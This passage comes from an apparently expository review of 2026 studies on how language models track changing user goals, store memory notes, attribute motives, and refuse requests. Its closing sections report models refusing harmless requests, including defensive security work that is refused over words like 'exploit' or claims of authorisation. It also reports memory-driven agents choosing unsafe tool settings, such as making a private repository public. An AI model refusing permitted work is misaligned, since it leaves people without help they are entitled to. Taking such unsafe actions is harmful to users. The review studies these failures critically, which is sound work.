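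Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted after each message in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details, but only 82% when the user had changed task twice. In the database conversations, they gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the user's current aim at every turn. This raised its accuracy after changes of task from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single full request. So most of this loss came from failing to keep track of the aim, but some remained when the model was told the aim.

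*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found a related failure, in which leading models treat things the user mentioned earlier as current after they no longer apply. If such a model keeps notes on its users, it could still attribute a goal to someone who gave it up several messages ago.

### Is the user partly to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that answering early is a fault. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive replies, so it is sensible for a model that receives half a request to guess what a typical user would mean and offer a provisional answer. The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. Laban's simulated users never object to a wrong assumption. They just mention the next fact, and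 the model interprets this as acceptance of its work so far.

According to Carberry, a cooperative speaker would mention an unusual goal. The simulated user breaks that convention by not correcting the assistant when it solves the wrong problem. A person who saw "three hours" would be more likely to reply, "No, some of them melt."

Liu and colleagues support their view by splitting the work between two models. A "Mediator" rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, which an "Assistant" then answers. The Mediator follows rules that a third model, the "Refiner", extracts from examples that pair a failed conversation with a full request that succeeded on the same problem. The Refiner used only five problems from each task, and the researchers left those out of the test. They also put the pieces in a more logical order than Laban's team had, and kept only the first four of the six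 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Full request | Split request | Split request, rewritten | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

GPT-5.2's four separate scores for full requests actually average about 91, which would raise the share of its loss recovered by rewriting to 57%. Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss in each case. Forgetting seems to be a smaller part of the problem, because summarising the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5%.

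The recovery is substantial, but it doesn't show that Liu and colleagues have the right explanation. The Assistant sees the rewritten request instead of the original conversation, so it no longer sees its own wrong answers. One of the Refiner's rules requires the Mediator to ignore the AI's responses and collect facts only from the user. If models fail because they rely too much on their earlier answers, as Laban and colleagues believe, rewriting should also help by removing those answers.

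The experiment also doesn't show that the Mediator learns how particular people express themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users all behave in much the same way, so there were hardly any personal habits to learn. It's also unclear whether the rules work better than simply collecting the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% in Laban's study when it received all the pieces in one message, and 73.9% after rewriting in Liu's study, although the two studies differed in other ways.

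Their theoretical argument is too strong. They claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user means. That information is missing after the first message, but the user has revealed everything by the last one, and models do well when they receive the same facts all at once. The training in *Found in Conversation* also closed much of the gap for a small model.

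Their defence of tentative answers is more convincing. "Three hours, if none of them melt" gives the user something useful and states an assumption the user can correct. The danger is that the assistant will treat the lack of an objection as agreement. But it would also be wrong to assume the opposite, as one of the Refiner's rules does by treating a user who has not explicitly approved an answer as dissatisfied with it. That rule fits this simulator better than it fits people, who often accept an answer without saying so.

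### Searching for users who expose mistakes

Laban's team chose how the simulated user would behave. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method, TIPER, that searches for kinds of user that make a particular agent fail. It starts with the ordinary cooperative user. GPT-5.5 reads some of the agent's conversations with this user, looks for a weakness and rewrites the user's general instructions to expose it. If the agent does worse with the new user, that user can become the starting point for further changes. After 15 rounds, the researchers pick the most damaging user and test it on a set of new tasks, three times each.

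A search like this could produce failures by making tasks impossible, for instance by having the user give false facts. Even without a search, in an older test with varied users, Xie and colleagues found that the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task in 28% of 872 conversations. TIPER therefore has two other models check that the user kept to the assigned goal and facts. People then reviewed 150 failures that had passed this check, judged 148 of the tasks valid, and identified a mistake by the agent in 143.

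GPT-5.4 did worse with the new users in all 12 settings, by between 5.8 and 33.7 percentage points. On the maths problems from Laban's study, its score fell from 89.9% to 56.2%. The researchers repeated the search for six other agents in four of these settings. Including GPT-5.4, scores fell in all 28 combinations of agent and setting, with a median drop of 22.9 points, but in 8 of them the drop was within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 lost only 0.8 points in maths.

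To see what had gone wrong, Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of GPT-5.4 conversations in which the same task succeeded with the ordinary user and failed with the new user. Two models labelled the users' behaviour, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. In customer-service tasks such as telecom support, the most common behaviours were giving sparse information (28% of the labels shown), adding requests gradually (22%) and asking for one step at a time (21%). In everyday tasks such as ordering deliveries, they were adding requests gradually (55%) and bundling several actions together (25%).

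Another user behaviour was leaving the agent's assumptions uncorrected. This and sparse information often went with the agent trusting what a user reported without checking it. When users added requests gradually, agents tended to consider only some of the options or wrongly assume that a tool was unavailable. Xie and colleagues identify three recurring weaknesses: losing track of changing requests, failing to check uncertain information, and committing before resolving all the relevant options and constraints.

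The third failure is premature commitment, which fits the idea that agents accept the first plausible reading unless somebody objects. But the drops in score combine all these failures, so they don't measure how often agents commit too early. The same user behaviour was also linked to several kinds of failure, and the researchers describe these links as associations rather than causes. Because TIPER looks for the most damaging users, its results show how badly an agent can do with an awkward but honest user, not how often it fails with ordinary ones.

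### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Ordinary simulated users are too helpful. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models trained as assistants behave when they play users. These models tend to write long, formal messages and keep cooperating until the task is done, whereas real people get frustrated, lose trust and leave.

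One test used 735 real conversations in which the user gave up after eight exchanges. A model read each conversation from the start and predicted after every reply whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would leave in only 26% of the conversations and identified the right moment in 3.9%. Gemini 3 Flash did better, with 59% and 10.7%. Picking one of the eight exchanges at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

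Jeong and colleagues also looked for the source of this bias inside the models. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it wrote made its messages shorter and more casual. It also made the model predict that users would leave 67% of the time, up from 48%, but hardly improved its predictions of when they would leave. In simulated maths tutoring, the change brought the model's writing style closer to that of real students, but it exaggerated the behaviour the model had been told to show by an average of 18 percentage points compared with real students.

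Xie and colleagues compared their simulated users with records of real people, using an index that covers how users write, what they disclose, and how they respond to questions and mistakes. In airline support, real people scored 90.7, the ordinary simulated user 67.5 and TIPER's user 73.1. In retail, the scores were 92.5, 72.0 and 74.3. TIPER's users, which exposed more failures, were slightly more realistic than the ordinary ones but still scored well below real people.

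These differences bias the results in both directions. A simulated user who never gives up lets an agent succeed in conversations that a real person would have abandoned. For similar reasons, Laban and colleagues think their experiments underestimate how often models get lost with real people. But their simulated user also withholds facts and lets obvious errors pass, which probably makes the models look worse than they would with someone who objects. The results also depend on which model plays the user. In Xie and colleagues' telecom experiment, the agent's score dropped by 25.3 points when GPT-5.4 played the user, but by between 4 and 5 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 followed the same instructions.

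## Experiments on what assistants add to a user's profile

A wrong guess about a user usually disappears when the conversation ends, but an assistant with memory can carry it into the next one. The assistant saves short notes about the user, such as "User is vegetarian". When the user returns, the software gives the model some or all of these notes along with the new message. Guesses and facts usually look the same in the notes, so the model can easily treat an old guess as evidence.

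In the example of the copied files, the probability on Friday that the employee was leaving was 25%. Suppose that on Monday the employee declines a meeting planned for next month, which is twice as likely if they are leaving as if they are staying. An assistant that had kept the 25% would raise it to 40%. An assistant that had saved "User is planning to leave", and treated its notes as 95% reliable, would be 97% sure. Both assistants saw the same weak evidence, so the second one's extra confidence comes from its own note.

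Users seldom ask for these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 notes from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, and only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. About half the notes in the first study described the user's mental life, mostly what the user wanted.

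Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each user's history supported the notes. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, it rated the note "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported because the user had only asked for "bands like Nirvana". Some notes rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. But the history included earlier notes, so a note that repeated an old mistake could count as supported. This probably made little difference, since the average rating was 4.11 out of 5 when GPT-4o was given only the user's messages from the same conversation, and 4.25 with the full history.

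### What models add to three facts

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested models that had much less information about the user. Its benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model receives only three casual remarks, which typically reveal a job and a hobby or two. A third of the users fit common stereotypes, a third defy them, and the rest do neither.

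One of these users is Alex Chen, who mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat, Pixel, that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model has to do six things for Alex:

- write a dating profile
- plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city
- write a letter of recommendation
- choose a $100 birthday present
- describe Alex's home
- say what stresses Alex most

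Twelve models did this for all 150 users. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, then picked out 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Alex enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | Another user, who watched anime until 4 a.m., might be a night owl |
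| Stereotype | An association with a group | Alex's flat has a modern, functional design |
| Fabricated | Nothing the user said | Alex wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure |

Sun and colleagues count fabrication and stereotyping as over-inference. The rate of over-inference ranged from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. Fabrication, at 31.1%, was about three times as common as stereotyping, at 10.5%. About a quarter of the claims restated something the user had said.

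An over-inferred claim can still be true. Alex's full profile includes cooking Italian food, so a model that guessed this would be right, but the judge would class the claim as fabricated. The judge also compared claims with the full profiles, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many were wrong, so their rates measure only how often models go beyond the evidence.

To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. For 95% of them, the two agreed on whether the claim was over-inferred. The annotator rejected 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable and accepted 6 of the 200 it had called over-inferred. If the same pattern held across all the claims, the mean would rise from 41.6% to about 46%. This check relies on one annotator, who followed the same rules as the judge.

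Models over-inferred less about users who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than about users who fitted them (44.8%), and all twelve models showed this difference. One user who defied stereotypes is a kindergarten teacher who knits and has just deadlifted 500 pounds. Models probably have fewer ready-made assumptions to apply to such a user, whereas a software engineer who climbs gives them little reason to doubt their assumptions.

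### Does the request invite invention?

The request about Alex's home, "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", asks for a guess, so it may seem unfair to count the guess as a fault. The table shows how much this matters by giving the results for each task, as percentages of claims.

| Task | Grounded | Over-inferred | Over-inferred, best model | Over-inferred, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
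| Home | 15.0 | 57.8 | 52.5 | 63.9 |
| Letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 48.2 | 41.3 | 56.4 |
| Source of stress | 22.0 | 39.8 | 34.3 | 45.3 |
| Weekend plan | 26.0 | 38.7 | 34.4 | 46.1 |
| Dating profile | 34.0 | 28.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Birthday present | 40.0 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 34.2 |

(The paper's abstract gives 59% for the most imaginative task, but its tables give 57.8%.)

The objection explains part of the result. More than half of the over-inferred claims come from the home task and the letter task, and the letter needs achievements that nobody has mentioned. Without those two tasks, the over-inference rate is still about 34%. An assistant can choose a present for Alex without inventing anything, since a chalk bag would suit any climber, but even the best model over-inferred more than a fifth of its claims on that task.

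A stronger objection is that the judge could not use the request itself as evidence when scoring. If someone asked for a weekend plan, the claim that they were planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated. A person who wants a dating profile is presumably hoping to meet somebody, so part of the "fabricated" claim about Alex is well supported. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes their rates an upper bound for such tasks, but defend it by arguing that a real assistant has no privileged access to what the user intends. That defence is weak, because the assistant can read the request.

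Models also did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could reasonably infer and explain why. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. The comparison is rough because "incorrect" may not mean the same as "unsupported", but the gap suggests that models can be careful when the task requires it. Deciding what to save about a user is more like making this list than writing a dating profile, which may help explain why only 9% of the real ChatGPT notes had weak support or none. Another possible reason is that those users had told ChatGPT far more than three things. The 42% is better read as a warning against saving claims from an assistant's own creative writing than as an estimate of how many saved notes are unsupported.

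### Asking a model to check itself

After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to extract the claims from its own answer and sort them into the same four classes. If models did this well, a designer could use the results to filter out guesses before saving anything. The table compares some of the models' reports with the judge's findings.

| Model | Over-inference the model reported | Over-inference the judge found |
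|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across the twelve models, those with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher measured rates. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relationship. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label claims more strictly, and that this strictness also makes them write more carefully. But the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and the result depends heavily on a few models. Leaving out Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini weakens the correlation to −0.33. Also leaving out the two DeepSeek models, which had the next lowest self-reported rates, makes it slightly positive, at +0.29. The safer conclusion is that a low self-reported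 rate is not evidence that a model over-infers less than others.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. For each model, Sun and colleagues tested whether its self-reported rate could separate answers with above-median over-inference from the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the worse half has a higher self-reported rate than one from the better half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight of the twelve scored at least 0.75.

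Some of this success may come from recognising the task. Descriptions of homes contain far more over-inference than suggestions for presents, so a model could score well above 0.5 just by judging those descriptions more harshly. The test also ranks whole answers, not individual claims, and the model and the judge often extracted different claims. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per answer in its own work, while the judge found 12. A designer who wants to filter individual notes would need a more direct test.

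### Guesses that accumulate

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues tracked how user profiles grow. Each model started with three facts about a user and updated a written profile after each of eight new messages. The profile had headings for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

GPT-5.5's profiles contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano's grew only from 14.5 to 15. Nine of the twelve models added attributes at a roughly steady rate. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per round, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70% to 82% and mostly rewrote the profile each time.

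We can conclude little from the growth. The pilot had only two users, and the prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. A heading such as "predictions" also encourages guesses. Each message provided new evidence, and the counts don't separate reasonable inferences from unsupported ones.

The lack of corrections is more informative, because the prompt did allow them. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In round 2, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In round 7, the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", but GPT-5.5 kept the entry. The remark makes the entry doubtful but doesn't contradict it, since the user might have gone to cities for work. A rule that removes entries only after a direct contradiction can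 therefore leave a wrong guess in the profile.

### True preferences in the wrong place

A note can be accurate and still mislead the assistant about what the user wants now. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The paper's benchmark, RPEval, pairs a stored preference with a new request. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, consider it alongside general suggestions, or follow it strictly, as it should when a vegetarian orders food.

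GPT-4.1 generated the requests, then invented preferences to fit each of the three answers. This produced 8,255 pairs, and human annotators checked the 953 used for testing. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people and models chose the right answer. The prompt reminded the models to consider whether the preference applied.

| | Should ignore | Should consider | Should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
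| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models were much worse than people at ignoring irrelevant preferences. When a request came with three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, people classified the whole set correctly 75% of the time and GPT-5 never did. When the models wrote replies instead of classifying preferences, GPT-4.1 treated an irrelevant preference correctly in 2% of cases and GPT-5 in 8%. Both always treated relevant preferences correctly. In one case, a parent who liked high-protein food asked for healthy dishes for a child who had started to enjoy vegetables, and GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp.

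The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators worked from written criteria that the models weren't given, and Feng and colleagues dropped pairs whose labels remained in dispute. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Feng and colleagues claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results are mixed. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, was the worst at ignoring them when classifying and the best when writing replies.

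Assistants often fail to act on what they remember about a user, and telling them to rely less on memory could make this worse. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, checking whether each system could recall a preference when asked and whether it acted on that preference when it mattered. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. In the paper's example, an assistant learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Systems acted least often on preferences about health and therapy.

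The two studies are compatible. RPEval puts the preference beside the request, where it is hard to overlook, while the second study spreads preferences across dozens of conversations. An assistant could therefore overuse the preferences its memory system places beside a request and neglect the rest.

### Memories that change what an agent does

The parent can see the chicken in the vegetable recipes and object. Mistakes are harder to notice when an assistant acts through other software, because users seldom inspect each setting it chooses. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses 105 scenarios to test whether personal memories affect these settings. In one, an agent has a memory that the user skims novels, and the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent should choose the "comprehensive" data check, but the memory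 can lead it to choose "quick".

The memories reflected one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. With these memories, the eight models changed 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse. With neutral memories of similar length and detail, they changed only 5% to 12%, so having personal information in the prompt does not by itself explain the effect.

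This was deliberately a worst case. Claude Opus 4.6 revised the scenarios over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 fail as badly as possible, and some memories shared words with the settings they affected. Dabas and colleagues therefore replaced the memories with others about the same trait, written for different scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%, so more than half of its effect depended on how closely the memories matched the task.

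*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) applied the same benchmark to six models with four memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent people can run on their own computers. GPT-4o-mini scored how far each agent's settings departed from safe ones. The table shows the percentage of cases counted as failures.

| Model | No memory | With memory, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
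| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 77.1–91.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.6 | 37.1–48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 40.0–65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7 | 82.9–97.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 | 62.9–85.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 65.7–74.3 |

Every memory system increased failures in every model, and OpenClaw always increased them least. The average failure rate rose from 38.6% without memory to between 61% and 76%, depending on the system. The paper's introduction gives the no-memory average as 5.1%, which its table contradicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest failures without memory but nearly the most with it, so a model's failure rate without memory doesn't predict how well it ignores irrelevant memories. All 30 failure rates are multiples of 1/35, which suggests they come from 35 scenarios instead of 105. The increases for Claude and Gemini are large enough to be convincing even with 35 scenarios, but some of the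 smaller ones may be due to chance.

How the notes are written seems to contribute. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often drop the context when they save something, so a remark about novels can become an unsupported claim that the user prefers speed in everything. But the effect also appeared when the model saw the full memories with their context. In Llama 3.3 70B, these memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be hasty or frugal. Counteracting that shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases, which suggests that the model was treating a fact about the user partly as an instruction.

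Real tools have similar settings. Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They then tried to cause failures in isolated copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one of these tests, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led GPT-5.2 to make public a code repository that should have been private under US health-privacy rules.

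## Experiments on the motives that models attribute

Some of the unsupported claims in user profiles were biased towards stereotypes. Wrong explanations of behaviour could also be biased, attributing too much kindness, malice or careful calculation. Random mistakes about motives would lead an assistant to judge some people too favourably and others too harshly. A consistent bias is worse in one respect, because the assistant would make the same mistake with everyone.

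### Why did the doctor report a colleague?

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how models and people judge motives in a whistleblowing case. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for services that were never provided. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm.

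Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues had earlier collected the human ratings from two samples, of 125 and 742 people. The main model was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, which answered as 200 invented respondents for each version. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated concern for others about one point higher than people did and self-interest about one point lower. It rated the wish to harm between 0.47 and 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same direction on all three motives, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point.

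*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), an earlier study of the same case, found this lean in five other models. Most of these models broadly agreed with people about which versions of Dr Bauer had the better character, so comparing only their verdicts would have missed the difference in the motives they attributed. People rated a doctor who reported no higher on concern for others than one who kept quiet, but the models rated the doctor who reported between 0.65 and 3.52 points higher. People also rated the doctor who reported 0.66 points higher on the wish to harm, while the models' ratings changed little or inconsistently.

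Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on both duty and concern for others, so its ratings aren't generous to everyone. It seems to idealise the person who does the right thing.

### Malice that appears only with a reason

A rating scale presents the wish to harm as a possible motive, so Wu and Shi used a parallel case to see which motives the model would name unprompted. In this case, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Brotzeller's team had asked 201 people to explain the employee's behaviour in their own words. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. The table gives the percentage of answers that named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

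| What the employee did | People | Gemma | Gemma, with an irrelevant sentence added | Gemma, with a grudge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Told someone inside the company | 11.8 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Told the regulator | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3 | 1 | 7 | 93 |

In total, 23 of the 201 people named such a motive, compared with 1 of Gemma's 400 original completions. The people answered in German and could write as much as they liked, while Gemma read an English translation and the researchers kept only the first sentence of each completion. These differences probably don't explain most of such a large gap.

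The irrelevant sentence, which said that Stephan had moved an armchair in his apartment, tested whether adding any sentence at all would lead to answers that named malice. It mostly didn't, but it did change Gemma's other answers. The share of them that named duty rose from 35% to 72% when Stephan reported inside the company, and fell from 25% to 2% when he went to a newspaper. Gemma's free-text figures for duty are therefore too unstable to show much about how it differs from people.

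Wu and Shi conclude that the model can attribute malice but needs the story to supply a reason. Until it does, a wish to harm is nearly missing from the explanations the model considers. Once the story mentions the grudge, the model may give it too much weight. Gemma named a wish to harm in 69% of completions even when Stephan kept quiet, although his silence would seem to protect the colleagues he resents. He may have been saving the information for later. Nobody showed people the version with the grudge, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 55% to 93% is excessive. But an assistant that worked this way could go from never considering a hostile motive to favouring it after a single remark.

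### Does the model hide what it infers?

Gemma might give low ratings of malice because it doesn't infer malice, or it might infer malice and leave it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged accusations. Wu and Shi used linear probes to distinguish between these explanations.

As a language model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for texts with a certain property and low for texts without it. Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, differing only in the sentence stating the person's motive, and trained one probe per motive. They then applied the probes to Gemma's activity just before it gave its rating.

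To compare the probe reading with the rating, they rescaled each so that 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated a wish to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. The table gives the results for the two versions they had chosen in advance as the basis for their conclusions.

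| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences between probe and rating are within the margin of error. The low ratings match a weak internal signal, so there is no sign that Gemma inferred malice but left it out of its ratings. For duty and concern, the ratings are well above the internal signal, which Wu and Shi interpret as virtue that the model adds when it reports.

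The finding about malice depends on how accurate the probes are. The probe for the wish to harm did well in checks. It read between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that motive outright, and a sentence hinting at a grudge raised the probe reading and the rating by similar amounts. But a sentence about the two doctors competing for a position raised the rating of self-interest by 0.50 and the self-interest probe's reading by only 0.03. That probe may miss self-interest that a story only implies, so its agreement with the low ratings is weaker evidence.

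There is also some reason to doubt the finding about virtue. When the story stated that Dr Bauer hoped to advance his career, the rating of self-interest (1.13 to 1.30) was far above the probe reading (0.57 to 0.68). Ratings can therefore exceed the internal signal for an unflattering motive too, so part of the excess for duty may come from how the two scales line up. The evidence is stronger for concern for others, because the probe detected almost none of it while the rating was three-quarters of the way up the scale.

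Wu and Shi also altered Gemma's internal activity, shifting it towards the pattern for texts that state a wish to harm. This brought the ratings of both malevolent motives to about the human level, which suggests that the pattern influences the answers. But it also moved the rating of concern for others further above the human level, and no single change made all four ratings match people's.

The biggest limit is that the story has no true motive. Dr Bauer is fictional, so the human ratings are a comparison and not a standard of truth. People may be too quick to suspect whistleblowers, in which case the models' view could be the more accurate one. Wu and Shi could also examine the inside of only one small model, and the same ratings might have a different cause in Claude. (Wu received support from an Anthropic research programme. Anthropic had no role in the study.)

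### Crediting people with too much calculation

Older research found that models tend to treat people as rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A typical choice might be between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The second is worth $6 on average, but plenty of people would take the $5. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble worth more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.28, so reasoning step by step made it predict more rational choices.

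The models also inferred preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices between sets of sweets, or between sets of electric shocks, and judged which choices showed a stronger preference for a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for the sweets and 0.87 for the shocks. People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. An explanation that assumes too much calculation may therefore sound right to the reader, and agreement between models and people is poor evidence that either has found the true reason.

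These were models from 2024, and later tests had mixed results. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the other players choose at random, the best answer is about 33. If they have worked that out, it is about 22, and repeating the argument leads to 0. Real players seldom go that far. Five models from 2024 and 2025 played with more sophistication than the people in the original experiments. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, they often lost by playing "too smart".

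A model that picks a low number doesn't necessarily overrate its opponents, since it may just be giving the textbook solution. Alekseenko and colleagues also warn against generalising, because models were less sophisticated than people in a different game.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) includes a simpler example of reading too much into a choice. When told that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another, ChatGPT-4o inferred in every case that they preferred the first currency, although the larger number is enough to explain the choice.

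This kind of error could also make an assistant mistake a slip for a decision, as in the earlier example of the folder accidentally dragged into a shared space. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments included slips.

### Harmless requests that look hostile

Models are charitable towards whistleblowers, but they can be uncharitable towards people who ask them for help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 requests that could each come from someone with harmless or malicious motives. For instance, someone asking for classic jokes may be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. A model that sees only the request has to infer the motive from its prior assumptions or from details of the wording.

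Certain words can make models much more likely to refuse honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues counted generic advice as refusal and detected it by its phrasing, so some replies counted as refusals may have been poor answers.

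Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. The two groups might have differed in other ways, but the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the same tasks to leave out these mentions. Only about 6% of the requests included one, so the result rests on far fewer cases than the total number of requests.

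Campbell and colleagues suspect that models associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often pretend to have permission. Such a claim should increase suspicion only if attackers make it more often than honest users do. That could be true in the text a model learned from, and the model could still be wrong to suspect a defender who is doing their job.

Newer models also refuse harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 requests labelled harmless in public tests of refusal.

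| Model | Harmless requests refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 354 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 394 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 568 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 774 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,025 | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,403 | 23.7% |

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because these tests over-represent requests that look dangerous. Emotional wording may also lead models to refuse harmless requests. In *EmoRSS* (2026), two small models gave no substantive answer to 23% and 14% of 128 harmless but emotional requests, though some of those replies may have offered sympathy instead of refusing.

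### A refusal is not always an accusation

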